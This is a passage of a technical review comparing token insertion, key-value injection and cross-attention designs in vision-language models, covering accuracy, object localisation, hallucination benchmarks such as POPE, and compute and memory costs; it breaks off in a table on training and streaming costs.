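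Comparing several images was harder still for the adapted model. After further training on multi-image and video data, it scored 45.5 on MuirBench, a multi-image test, compared with 53.5 for the original model. It came much closer to the original on two video tests, scoring 51.0 compared with 52.0 on Video-MME and 59.5 compared with 61.6 on MVBench.

### Three designs trained alike

In the Surrey study, Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested which design performs best when each is trained from the start. They used three Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion. Every version had the SigLIP 2 encoder and the same number of visual tokens.

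The new parts were first trained on 558,000 captioned images. The encoder, projectors and language model were then trained together on about 700,000 instruction examples. For two of the Qwen models, this stage instead used 1.6 million examples, which included video and multiple images. This stage is full fine-tuning, which diverged when Laurençon and colleagues tried it with token insertion.

The cross-attention bridge follows Flamingo, with a gated layer for every layer of the language model, but it has no resampler. The key-value injection model is close to SAISA, with a separate projector for each layer.

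Token insertion scored highest overall with all five language models and both data mixtures. Key-value injection followed closely and sometimes scored highest on individual tests, while cross-attention scored much lower. The gaps were largest on text-reading and video tests. The paper plots these scores, and the charts show the order of the designs more clearly than the size of the gaps.

Cross-attention did much worse here than in Kyutai's revised comparison, where it was 1.5% behind and its layers started as copies of trained self-attention layers. The Surrey bridge adds large Flamingo-style layers and trains them on at most about two million examples, while Flamingo was trained on over two billion images and videos. The bridge's low scores may be largely due to too little training data.

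Key-value injection could also have been at a disadvantage. SAISA's separate projectors learned poorly unless training began with one projector shared by all the layers, and the Surrey paper doesn't describe such a step. Every design also made one pass over the same data, although token insertion uses much more computation per pass. Suharitdamrong and colleagues acknowledge that the other designs could train for longer with equal compute, which might narrow the gaps.

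The gap on reading text was studied by removing DocVQA, ChartQA and similar datasets from the smaller mixture, which left about 500,000 examples, and retraining the 0.5B model and others. Models with token insertion got worse on nearly every test, including tests with little text in the images. Models with the other two designs got worse on some tests and better on others. It seems that models with token insertion learn something more general from documents and charts, and that models with the other designs learn less from the same examples.

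Suharitdamrong and colleagues attribute this to attention between patches, which can combine the parts of a word split across them. ViCA's results suggest this is only part of the explanation. After retraining, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 57.1 on TextVQA without attention among patches and 56.9 without visual FFN updates, compared with 58.2 for the original. The two kinds of update therefore appear about equally useful for reading text, at least at 336 pixels. The image encoder, which the Surrey study also trained, could learn to combine more information across patches itself.

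### How much do visual tokens change with depth?

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure change. Zhang and colleagues, who developed LVIDA, compared the visual tokens at each layer $i$ of a token-insertion model with their starting vectors:

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\left(y_j^{0},\,y_j^{i}\right)$$

Here $y_j^{i}$ is visual token $j$ at layer $i$, and $n$ is the number of visual tokens. A value of 1 means every token still points in its original direction. In all their models, except at the final layer, the similarity stayed high for visual tokens and fell with depth for text tokens. They concluded that passing visual tokens through every layer is redundant. Krojer and colleagues likewise found that visual tokens change very little through the layers of frozen language models.

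Visual tokens may keep their direction mostly because their vectors are so long. Krojer and colleagues found that these vectors were often 10 to 100 times as long as those of text tokens. Each layer normalises a vector before computing an update, so a longer vector does not get a larger update. An update of length 1 at a right angle to the vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector has length 1, but by only about half a degree if it has length 100.

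Small changes of direction can still matter, because cosine similarity mostly reflects what all the patches have in common. Suppose four patches have the vectors (10, 1), (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, −1), where the sign of the second number separates letters from background. If a layer changes them to (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 1) and (10, −1), the average cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.99, even though half the patches have switched between letter and background.

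Suharitdamrong and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which detects such a change. It first subtracts the average vector over all patches and then compares how the patches relate to one another at two layers. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred vectors, with one row per patch, then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the four patches above, CKA is 0. The two measures can also disagree the other way round. If a layer rotated all the vectors by 90 degrees in the same plane, their cosine similarity could fall to 0 while CKA stayed at 1.

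By this measure, the visual tokens of the 0.5B token-insertion model change gradually from layer to layer on ChartQA images, and most in the later layers, while text tokens change most in the early layers. With key-value injection and cross-attention, the image vectors change abruptly between layers, but the text tokens still change smoothly.

The abrupt changes largely follow from the design of these two models, because each layer has its own projector and nothing constrains neighbouring projectors to be similar. The changes are not necessarily harmful. ViCA supplies identical visual tokens to every layer that uses them, so its CKA between those layers would be exactly 1, and it would be the ideal design if smoothness were what mattered.

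### Differences between neighbouring patches

In a second Surrey analysis, Suharitdamrong and colleagues examined what the changes contribute. They treated the visual tokens at each layer as a grid and separated it into spatial frequencies, as one can with an image's pixels. Low frequencies vary slowly across the picture, and the highest ones alternate from one patch to the next. The researchers then compared the strength of the highest frequencies with that of the lowest.

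Token insertion had the strongest high frequencies of the three designs. They grew stronger through the early and middle layers, then weakened sharply near the end. They were also stronger for DocVQA and ChartQA images than for ordinary photographs at nearly every layer. The other two designs had no such difference between kinds of image.

The paper links high frequencies to textures and edges. But the grid has only one vector per patch, so a high frequency here means that neighbouring patches have different vectors. Those differences could be useful on a printed page, where adjacent patches contain different letters. They could also be noise that the model never uses.

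To find out, Suharitdamrong and colleagues removed the highest frequencies and tested the models again. Their filter computes

$$\tilde{Z}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\odot\mathcal{F}(Z)\big)$$

where $Z$ is the grid of visual tokens at one layer and $\mathcal{F}$ converts it to spatial frequencies. The mask $M$ keeps everything up to 90% of the highest frequency and sets the rest to zero. They applied the filter to one quarter of the layers at a time.

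Scores fell most with token insertion at every model size, mainly on text and charts and mainly when the filter was in the two middle quarters. General-knowledge scores hardly changed. Scores fell much less with key-value injection and hardly at all with cross-attention. This experiment changes the visual tokens and measures the effect on answers, so it is better evidence than the frequency measurements alone. It shows that token insertion uses differences between neighbouring patches to read text.

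The comparison between designs is less reliable. In token insertion, information filtered out of a visual token stays missing in all later layers. In the other two designs, the next layer outside the filtered quarter gets a fresh projection of the encoder's features, so the same filter removes less information overall. This difference probably exaggerates the contrast between designs, but it can't fully explain it, because filtering the earliest layers of token insertion would then have done the most damage, and it did not. The other two designs also have weaker high frequencies before filtering, so the filter removes less from them, whatever the reason for their lower scores on text.

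### Similarity to text, and attention

Suharitdamrong and colleagues also projected the vectors of image and text tokens onto three dimensions. The two groups start apart and merge in the final layers with token insertion, but stay apart throughout with the other designs. They suggest that this convergence helps models that use token insertion to read text, because the language model can work with visual tokens that resemble words.

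That is possible, but the merging happens late. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, text tokens have received most of the image information they use by layer 14 of 32. The final layers prepare every token for predicting a word, so visual tokens may come to resemble text there as a side effect. Visual tokens can also be interpretable as text even when a three-dimensional plot shows them separate from text tokens. Krojer and colleagues found meaningful text matches for visual tokens even at the input, using cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. If visual tokens in the Surrey models also have much longer vectors than text tokens, that difference alone could separate the two groups in such a plot.

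The attention results are more informative. For each layer, the researchers added up the attention that a generated token gives to the image and averaged it over the heads. The totals were very similar for token insertion and key-value injection, so the researchers attribute the difference in accuracy to what the visual tokens contain. But the totals don't show which patches get the attention, so one design could still be better at finding the right patch.

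In both designs, the layers in which tokens attended to the image depended on the task. On a test of depth in photographs, they did so mainly in early layers, while on OCRBench attention to the image stayed high through the middle and late layers. ViCA's 7B model has no access to the image after layer 14, which may help explain its drop in score on OCRBench.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues built a hybrid that inserts visual tokens and also injects a second set as keys and values at every layer. It beat both of the designs it combines on most tests, plausibly because processing can remove useful detail as well as add it, and the hybrid gives every layer direct access to the encoder's features. But the hybrid also has twice as many visual tokens and many more projector weights, and the study has no control model with only those advantages.

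### Why the results differ

The two sides hardly disagree on general questions about photographs. The Surrey designs were close on such tests, apart from the weak cross-attention model, and LLaVA-1.5 lost a few per cent at most without its visual updates. ViCA's headline average understates the loss on text, because a 9% loss on one of nine tests, with no loss on the others, would lower the average by only one point.

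Image resolution is only a limited explanation. LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel images preserve little fine print for extra processing to use, but the Surrey models trained on the smaller mixture used only slightly larger images, at 384 pixels, and token insertion still had a clear lead on text.

Training data is a more plausible explanation. The Surrey mixture contains DocVQA and ChartQA, while LLaVA-1.5's mixture has much less text-heavy data. A model is unlikely to learn to process letters if its training data rarely includes questions about them, and removing the text-heavy examples hurt token insertion the most. EE-MLLM, which removes only the attention among patches, is also consistent with this explanation, since at 672 pixels it trailed a matched LLaVA-1.5 most on OCRBench and ChartQA.

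The evidence on video conflicts. Suharitdamrong and colleagues attribute token insertion's lead to attention between frames, which the other designs lack. But δ-Vision also lacks it and lost only one or two points on video. Its adapters were trained to imitate a model with this attention, so they may have learned to reproduce some of its effects. Many video questions may also need only one good frame. Liu and colleagues tested only single images, but they expect that video and multi-image tasks may need more interaction between visual tokens. The eight-point loss on MuirBench supports this expectation for multi-image tasks.

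A language model could also process visual tokens in only a few layers. When Liu and colleagues kept the visual FFN updates in only layers 5, 7 and 9, along with attention among patches, the retrained 7B model scored 57.9 on TextVQA, almost the same as the original's 58.2. They have not reported how this version does on documents, where the missing updates are most likely to matter.

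## Which design keeps answers closer to what the image shows?

An answer can be faithful to an image in the sense that the model can locate what it describes, or in the sense that it avoids object hallucination, which is describing objects that aren't there. The survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) cites evidence that training models to locate objects does not by itself reduce object hallucination.

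No published study appears to have trained all three designs the same way and then tested them on RefCOCO or on how often they invent objects in long answers. Böhle and colleagues compared cross-attention with token insertion on nine image tests, but these included neither RefCOCO nor POPE. Some studies compare two of the designs, mostly on POPE, and the rest of the evidence is indirect.

### Locating objects

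The closest thing to a matched test of location is ViCA's RefCOCO result, where its boxes were much less accurate than LLaVA-1.5's. There is no similar result for cross-attention bridges, but *PIN* (Dorkenwald, Barazani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a frozen bridge can convey location at all. It used OpenFlamingo, an open reproduction of Flamingo, and BLIP-2, which inserts 32 visual tokens. Both models had learned mainly from captions, and neither returned usable boxes when prompted for them.

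PIN adds a learned signal to the image encoder's output:

$$x_v^{*}=x_v+\psi(S)$$

Here $x_v$ holds the patch vectors, $S$ is a fixed code for each patch's position, and $\psi$ is a small network with 1.2 million weights. The added signal is the same for every image, so it can label positions but contains no information about a particular picture. Everything else stays frozen. Software made the training images by pasting up to three generated objects at random places on background images, which gave exact boxes without human labelling. The model had to complete a sentence about a named object's location by giving four coordinates.

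The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. The table gives the average IoU on photographs with at most three objects each from Pascal VOC, a standard object-detection dataset.

| Method | OpenFlamingo | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random box taken from other images | 0.22 | – |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 0.19 | – |
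| Learned tokens added to the resampler stage | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Learned tokens added to the image encoder | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| PIN | 0.45 | 0.44 |

An IoU of 0.45 is still rough, about what two equal boxes score when one is shifted sideways by three eighths of its width. But the two models score almost the same, so a bridge does not seem to prevent a language model from locating objects. Training on captions was probably the larger obstacle for both. We can infer less about LLaVA from this comparison, because both models first condense the image to a few dozen vectors and they use different language models.

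That compression could remove information about location. Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Space*, tested this on the Q-Formers of BLIP-2 and its successor InstructBLIP. They gave each Q-Former an image and a phrase, and trained a single linear layer to predict the box from the output vectors. On RefCOCOg, a version of RefCOCO, BLIP-2's frozen Q-Former scored 30.3. Training the Q-Former along with the linear layer raised the score to 71.7, slightly above the 68.9 of ViLT, a model of similar size that keeps all its patches. InstructBLIP's Q-Former scored 19.9 when frozen and 69.3 when trained.

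Predicting coordinates is hard for a single linear layer, so Pantazopoulos and colleagues also tried an easier task. They divided each image into a 3 by 3 grid and asked whether a statement such as "the dog is in the top left" was true. The frozen BLIP-2 Q-Former scored 69.5% and the trained one 81.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 92.3% for people. A four-layer probe raised the frozen Q-Former's RefCOCOg score only to 34.5. The Q-Former's 32 vectors can therefore hold location information, but BLIP-2's original training doesn't encode much of it in an accessible form. The frozen Q-Former did better with large objects near the centre of the image.

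The study did not test Flamingo's Resampler, which processes no text and so cannot match a phrase to a region. The study's results are about compression and training objectives, so they don't show whether token insertion or a bridge keeps answers closer to the image.

Inside the language model, locating an object depends on only a few attention heads. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) traced how LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, which both insert visual tokens, produce a bounding box. They removed tokens, blocked attention between tokens, and measured how much individual heads changed the output. The visual tokens on the object determined the edges of the box, but their arrangement within those edges hardly mattered. The important heads were in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and the middle to late layers of InternVL. Naming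 an object relied on largely different heads.

This may help explain ViCA's inaccurate boxes. Liu and colleagues chose its eight layers using TextVQA questions, which ask for words rather than boxes, so they may have cut off some of the heads that LLaVA uses for location. If so, a model with key-value injection in every layer could do better on RefCOCO. LVIDA is such a model, but Zhang and colleagues' nine tests of it did not include RefCOCO.

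### What POPE can detect

Half of POPE's yes-or-no questions are about objects that are absent from the image. Random questions use any absent object, popular ones use absent objects that are common in the dataset, and adversarial ones use absent objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The version in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) has 27,000 questions across three datasets.

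Removing visual updates hardly changes POPE scores once the model is retrained. The table shows these scores beside the same model's scores on a more demanding test. MM-Vet is the open-ended test from earlier sections, and MMStar is the multiple-choice one.

| Model and change | POPE | More demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no attention among patches, retrained | 86.8 → 87.1 | TextVQA 58.2 → 57.1 |
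| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no visual FFN updates, retrained | 86.8 → 87.3 | TextVQA 58.2 → 56.9 |
| Vicuna 7B, LVIDA in place of token insertion | 86.6 → 87.4 | MM-Vet 40.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, δ-Vision adapters in place of updates | 89.3 → 87.6 | MMStar 64.9 → 54.4 |
| Vicuna 7B, visual tokens dropped after layer 16 | 86.6 → 86.3 | TextVQA 63.7 → 52.7 |
| LVIDA with Llama 3.2 1B, image in the first layer only | 86.6 → 80.2 | MM-Vet 28.4 → 16.1 |

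The last two rows show that a model needs little of the image to do well on POPE. When Zhang and colleagues removed every visual token halfway through a token-insertion model, it lost 11 points on TextVQA but only 0.3 on POPE. When they supplied the image to LVIDA in a single layer, the model kept more than four fifths of its margin over guessing on POPE, while its MM-Vet score fell by 43%.

POPE still requires the image. When Liu and colleagues blocked all attention to the image in LLaVA-1.5, accuracy fell to 50.3%, which is chance. Without retraining, removing the visual FFN updates lowered it to 61.1%, and removing attention among patches lowered it to 79.8%. A stable POPE score is therefore good evidence that a model can still tell whether an ordinary object is present, but weak evidence about finer details.

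One reason is that a POPE question names the object. The model only has to match that name to something in the picture, whereas a model writing a caption has to choose which objects to mention. POPE also needs just one token of output, as *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out. It therefore cannot detect whether a model starts to neglect the image after two hundred words.

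Current models also score close to the maximum on random questions, which are the easiest. *SAVAA* (2026) reports accuracies on these of 91.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 93.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 91.0% for InternVL3.5-8B. The same models score lower on popular questions, at 86.0%, 88.5% and 82.9%. Differences of a point or less can also depend on how the evaluator extracts "yes" or "no" from the model's output, a problem that *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) examines.

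CHAIR, an older measure, suits long answers better. It counts the objects mentioned in a free-form caption that are missing from a list of annotated objects. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes it as an incomplete proxy for visual truth. A caption that correctly mentions a spoon loses credit if the annotators left the spoon out.

### Comparisons on longer answers

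*CoMemo* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a matched test of open-ended writing. It compares three 2B models trained on the same data with the same encoder and language model. The first uses a cross-attention bridge, and the second uses token insertion. The third, CoMemo, inserts the visual tokens and also makes them available through gated cross-attention layers, one for every four ordinary layers.

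| Test | Cross-attention | Token insertion | CoMemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 84.9 | 79.1 | 98.6 |
| Flickr captions | 68.9 | 65.4 | 78.5 |
| NoCaps captions | 62.9 | 60.0 | 78.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench (open-ended questions) | 50.8 | 62.9 | 66.9 |
| MMDU (long conversations about several images) | 31.5 | 28.7 | 38.7 |

Cross-attention does slightly better than token insertion on captions and long conversations, and much worse on LLaVA-Bench. None of these tests counts invented objects. Caption scores measure agreement with captions that people wrote, so a change in length or style can change the score even if the model makes just as many mistakes.

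CoMemo's large lead may not come only from its second route to the image, because the bridge also adds weights. Liu, Su and colleagues also gave CoMemo a new position scheme, in which each patch of a detailed tile takes the position of the matching patch in the overview image. The two routes were hard to balance. Only the projector and the bridge learn in the first stage of training, and if that stage runs too long, the model comes to depend on the bridge, which later fine-tuning does not fully correct. They therefore froze the gates partway through the stage. On reading text, CoMemo scored slightly below InternVL2-2B, which is essentially their token-insertion model (73.6 against 75.6 on ChartQA, and 72.6 against 74.2 on TextVQA).

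Zhao, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond Text*, did count invented objects. Their system, LACING, keeps LLaVA-1.5's data and language model but gives image and text separate softmaxes:

$$O=(W_I+W_T)\,V$$

For each token, the weights in $W_I$ cover only the image and add up to one, and the weights in $W_T$ do the same for the text. LACING thus weights the image separately from the text, as cross-attention does, but keeps the visual tokens in the sequence. It also lets image patches attend to each other in both directions.

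With the 7B model, the share of responses that contained an invented object fell from 46.7% to 27.9%. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 25.1% to 14.2%. However, LACING also changes how the model picks each word. It computes the scores of possible next tokens twice, once with the image ($\ell_c$) and once with a learned placeholder in its place ($\ell_u$), and combines them:

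$$\ell=\ell_u+\lambda(\ell_c-\ell_u)$$

With $\lambda$ above 1, this change favours words that the image makes more likely. Without the separate softmaxes, it lowered the share of responses with an invented object to 30.4%. A model with ordinary token insertion can therefore get most of the improvement, and the separate softmaxes lower the share by about another 2.5 points.

### Does attention to the image fade?

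The usual argument against token insertion is that a model attends less to the image as it writes. In a joint softmax, each new token takes some of the attention, while the number of patches stays fixed. In the earlier example of 576 patches and 20 text tokens, where each text token scores 3 points higher than a patch, the image gets 59% of the attention. After the model writes 300 more tokens with the same scores, the image gets 8%.

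Key-value injection uses the same joint softmax as LLaVA, so the image's share of attention also shrinks as the text grows. Supplying the image again in every layer doesn't help, because LLaVA's visual tokens are already available in every layer. Only a separate softmax, as in a cross-attention bridge or in LACING, keeps that share from shrinking. Real models don't have fixed attention scores, though, and could learn to compensate.

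Measurements suggest that they compensate only in part. Zhao and colleagues found that LLaVA's attention to visual tokens declined over about 250 tokens of output and was substantial only in the first two layers. Distance may add to the effect, since Liu, Su and colleagues show that rotary position embeddings tend to weaken the link between tokens that are far apart, and splitting an image into tiles increases the distance. *Concentric Causal Attention* reorganised the visual tokens and their mask during training, and POPE accuracy rose by 5.5, 7.9 and 6.7 points on its three datasets. This suggests that the arrangement of the tokens matters even in one-word answers, and that developers can fix it without giving up token insertion.

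Average attention to the image can fall without harm, since many words in a long answer don't depend on the image. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, tracked attention in four models word by word. Attention to earlier output grew as the answer got longer, but attention to the image still peaked at the words that needed it. When they blocked attention, the models sometimes fell back on what is usual in text, so these peaks contribute to the answers.

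### Attempts to correct it

*Vision Inference Former* feeds the encoder's uncompressed features into the language model's hidden states throughout decoding. Its examples compare the modified model with LLaVA-1.5-7B. In one, both models describe a row of traffic cones, and LLaVA's description becomes inaccurate in the second half. In another, LLaVA places a woman's blue bag in her hand, while the modified model correctly places it on her shoulder.

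The bag example is a poor fit for the argument about fading, because it is a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, so no earlier output can draw attention away from the image. Additional training could also explain some of the improvement, since the modified model was trained on about 1.8 million instruction examples, compared with 665,000 for the standard LLaVA-1.5.

A more direct approach is to train the attention itself. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, found that the patches relevant to an answer received less attention than the average patch, even after ordinary fine-tuning. They added a loss that penalises the difference between the model's attention over the patches and a target that marks the relevant ones. They derived the targets from the geometry of synthetic pictures or from existing box and point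 annotations on photographs. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Task | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting where lines cross | 47.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% |
| Tracing a line between points | 49.6% | 53.8% | 62.2% |
| Giving the coordinates of a patch | 6.1% | 28.6% | 44.9% |
| Pointing to objects in photographs | 16.8% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| RefCOCO | 90.1% | 90.7% | 91.5% |

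In the first two tasks, the attention loss may have helped because it supplies information that the text answer lacks about where to look. But in the patch task, the correct answer already states the location, and the attention loss still added 16 points. This suggests that next-token training is an inefficient way to teach a model where to attend. On RefCOCO, where the original model already did well, the loss added less than a point. None of these gains required a change to token insertion.

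Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Model with Depth and Spatial-Aware Key-Value Refinement*, edit the image's entries in the KV cache before the model writes its answer. This is a correction to existing token-insertion models and not a form of key-value injection. They had noticed that the keys of neighbouring patches pointed in scattered directions in cases where a model hallucinated. Their method replaces each patch's key and value with a weighted average of the others:

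$$\hat{k}_j=\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}k_i,\qquad \hat{v}_j=\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}v_i$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is larger when two patches are close together in the picture or at a similar depth. A separate model estimates the depth. The language model needs no training.

On six parts of MME, the total score rose from 892.7 to 926.0 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 825.0 to 872.6 for the older Qwen-VL, but fell slightly for Qwen2.5-VL, from 1042.9 to 1040.0. These parts are small. Liu, Kamath and colleagues note that the part on whether objects exist has 60 questions, and one more correct answer there can add five points, which is all LLaVA-1.5 gained on it. LLaVA-1.5's largest gain was 22.5 points on reading text, but it lost 21 points on recognising film posters.

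Lee and colleagues also wrote four questions, such as which object is closest, for each of 50 images with overlapping objects. Accuracy on these questions rose by 41.4%. Because the depth model adds new information about the scene, this result doesn't show that the language model made better use of the information it already had.

### Attention weight is not the same as use

Attention to the image is an imperfect measure of how much the model relies on the image, and all these arguments depend on it. A patch with a high attention weight adds little to the layer's output if its value vector is small, and later layers may not use what it adds.

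Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found patches like this in LLaVA-1.5. A few visual tokens received high attention whatever word the model was processing, including tokens that had nothing to do with the word. The same thing happens in text-only models with tokens such as the one that marks the start of the text. These tokens, called attention sinks, have extreme values at a few fixed places in their hidden states. Kang and colleagues identify them with the measure

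$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in D}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^2}}$$

where $n$ is the length of the vector and $D$ is the set of those places, numbers 1,415 and 2,533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A token counts as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, that single entry then makes up about a tenth of the squared length.

Removing the visual sinks made no significant difference to the model's answers, so total attention to the image can overstate how much the model uses it. Kang and colleagues also redirected attention from the sinks to other patches in heads that focus on the image. They report that this improved results on general, hallucination and vision-centred tests without retraining. How attention is distributed over the patches may therefore matter more than the total.

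Simply increasing attention to the image has worked less well. *SAVAA* compares several methods of this kind on POPE. One of them, PAI, lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on popular questions from 86.0% to 84.1%. The model recognised more of the objects that were present (up from 93.8% to 95.1%), but a smaller share of its "yes" answers were right (down from 81.8% to 78.8%). PAI made the model answer "yes" more often without making it better at telling present objects from absent ones.

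Still, attention does contain useful information about hallucination. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) predicts errors on POPE from how each head divides its attention among four sources in the context. Its scores range from 0.91 to 0.97 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. But these attention patterns may not cause the errors, because an earlier failure in the model may change how it attends. Tests that change particular heads are more convincing when they include a control, as *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* does by also changing random heads in the same layers.

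Removing visual tokens measures their use more directly, but the results can be hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues dropped half of the visual tokens in the deeper layers. On LLaVA-Bench, the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 barely changed (64.4 to 63.9), while their version with separate softmaxes fell from 70.3 to 10.5. They conclude that their version uses the image throughout its layers. But a model that had only lost half of its visual tokens should still write plausible answers, so a score of 10.5 suggests that the change disrupted the model more generally.

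*Revisit What You See* (2025) instead removed the image and replayed the same captions, so that only the model's probabilities could change. With the image, the model gave objects that were in it more probability on average than invented ones. Without the image, the order reversed. At the steps where the model had invented an object, invented objects received more probability both with and without the image. The image therefore generally informs the output, but at those steps it did not outweigh what the text made likely.

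This kind of test could compare the three designs at different points in a long answer. Total attention is a poor substitute because it was nearly the same for token insertion and key-value injection in the Surrey comparison.

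## What does each design cost, and why do most current models insert tokens?

Token insertion uses the most compute and memory per image of the three designs, because every visual token passes through the whole language model and then stays in its KV cache. Most leading open models use it anyway, as Böhle and colleagues note in *CASA*. How much the extra compute and memory matter depends mainly on how many images a model has to hold at once.

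### Computation per layer

Suppose a prompt has $n$ visual tokens and $m$ text tokens, and the language model has width $d$. The first two rows of the table show the cost of one layer as estimated by Zhang and colleagues, who developed LVIDA. The last two rows apply the same counting method to a Flamingo-style bridge.

| Design | Attention | FFN |
|---|---|---|
| Token insertion | $(n+m)^2d$ | $8(n+m)d^2$ |
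| Key-value injection | $m(n+m)d$ | $8md^2$ |
| Bridge, ordinary layer | $m^2d$ | $8md^2$ |
| Bridge, each added layer | $mnd$ | $8md^2$ |

A bridge that adds one layer for every ordinary layer would need as much attention computation as key-value injection and twice as much FFN computation. Most bridges add far fewer layers.

Replacing token insertion with key-value injection shrinks both terms by the same factor:

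$$\frac{m(n+m)d}{(n+m)^2d}=\frac{8md^2}{8(n+m)d^2}=\frac{m}{n+m}$$

Zhang and colleagues used 728 visual tokens and 64 text tokens. Text therefore makes up 64/792 of the tokens, or about 8%, so the language model should need about 92% less computation. Their measurements come close to that. Each table cell gives the figure for token insertion, then for LVIDA.

| Language model | Computation (billion operations) | Saving | Time to first token (ms) | Peak memory (GB) |
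|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1,750 → 161 | 90.8% | 58.1 → 29.1 | 9.4 → 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,040 → 192 | 90.6% | 54.9 → 23.4 | 9.1 → 5.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5,310 → 525 | 90.1% | 119.8 → 37.6 | 15.2 → 9.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 10,800 → 1,310 | 87.9% | 215.6 → 54.4 | 24.3 → 17.2 |

The formulas leave out the work of turning patch vectors into keys and values in every layer, which accounts for the missing few per cent. For Vicuna, LVIDA applies 302 million key and value weights to each of 728 patches, with two operations per weight, for a total of about 440 billion operations. Adding this to 8.1% of 10,800 billion gives 1,313 billion, almost exactly the reported figure.

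The speedup is much smaller than the reduction in computation. Vicuna's computation fell by a factor of eight and its time to the first token by a factor of four. For TinyLlama the factors were eleven and two, probably because a short sequence leaves much of a GPU idle. Every design also needs about 671 billion operations for the image encoder, which lowers the computation saved to 83% for Vicuna and 66% for TinyLlama. Longer questions reduce the saving further. With 200 text tokens instead of 64, LVIDA saved 75% of the computation in Vicuna.

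Most of the computation for a single image comes from running its tokens through the FFNs and other weight matrices, and it grows in proportion to the number of tokens. At width 4,096 and 792 tokens, the attention term is only 2.4% of the FFN term, and the two become equal at $8d$, or 32,768 tokens. For single images, then, the formulas don't support the claim in *LaVi* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) that inserting even 576 visual tokens takes so much computation because attention grows quadratically. Quadratic growth becomes a serious problem with long videos and documents of many pages.

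Developers can also reduce computation while still inserting tokens. FastV, which Zhang and colleagues tested for comparison, drops half of the visual tokens after the third layer. It cut Vicuna's computation by 42% and lowered its TextVQA score from 63.7 to 62.7. LVIDA cut computation by more than twice as much and scored 61.4.

### The memory one image takes up

In the KV cache of the 7B LLaVA-1.5, one image takes

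$$576 \times 32 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 301{,}989{,}888 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 302 MB (the 288 MiB given earlier). The factors are the visual tokens, the layers, one key and one value, the width, and two bytes per number. The model's weights take about 13.5 GB, so the cache for 45 images would be as large as the model itself.

Key-value injection doesn't shrink this cache by itself, because a system that injects the image in all 32 layers still needs keys and values in all 32. Storing only the encoder's output would take 1.2 MB, but the software would then have to recompute the keys and values for each new word. With LVIDA-style matrices, that would take about 23 times as much computation as generating the word. ViCA saves memory by using the image in only eight layers, so it needs 75 MB.

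A bridge stores image keys and values only for its added layers, but those layers take up memory too. The 11B Llama 3.2 Vision has about 1.7 billion added weights, which take 3.5 GB. An image with 2,308 visual tokens, the average in Meta's training data, takes about 76 MB of cache with the bridge. It would take about 303 MB if its tokens were inserted into the underlying 8B language model. The bridge saves 227 MB per image, so it saves more memory than its weights use once a GPU holds 16 images at the same time. A busy server can easily reach that number, but a laptop answering questions about one photograph probably won't. The largest Llama 3 with vision has about 100 billion added weights, which take 200 GB.

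A model with inserted tokens can also discard most of its image cache. Tu, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2025), in *VL-Cache*, do this in three steps:

1. The model processes the whole prompt as usual.
2. Software measures how much attention the text after the image gives to each cached token, and how widely each layer spreads its attention.
3. It gives more space to layers with widely spread attention, and deletes the tokens with the lowest scores from each layer.

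With 10% of the cache left, models kept 98% of their accuracy on most of the tasks tested. They wrote each further word up to seven times faster and completed a request with a 100-token answer up to 2.3 times faster. The method reduces memory use and writing time but not the initial computation on the prompt. It also chooses which tokens to keep based on the current question, so a follow-up about another part of the picture may need tokens that have already been deleted.

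### Training and live video

Böhle and colleagues measured both designs on a single GPU with their 2B language model. In the streaming test, the model receives one video frame at a time and writes five text tokens about each. Their paper gives no unit for memory, but it is probably gigabytes, since the weights of a 2B model take about 4 GB.

| Design | Training memory | Text tokens per second in training | Frames per second in streaming | Streaming memory |
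|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 32.9 | 1,817 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Cross-attention in place of some self-attention layers | 29.0 | 1,995 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
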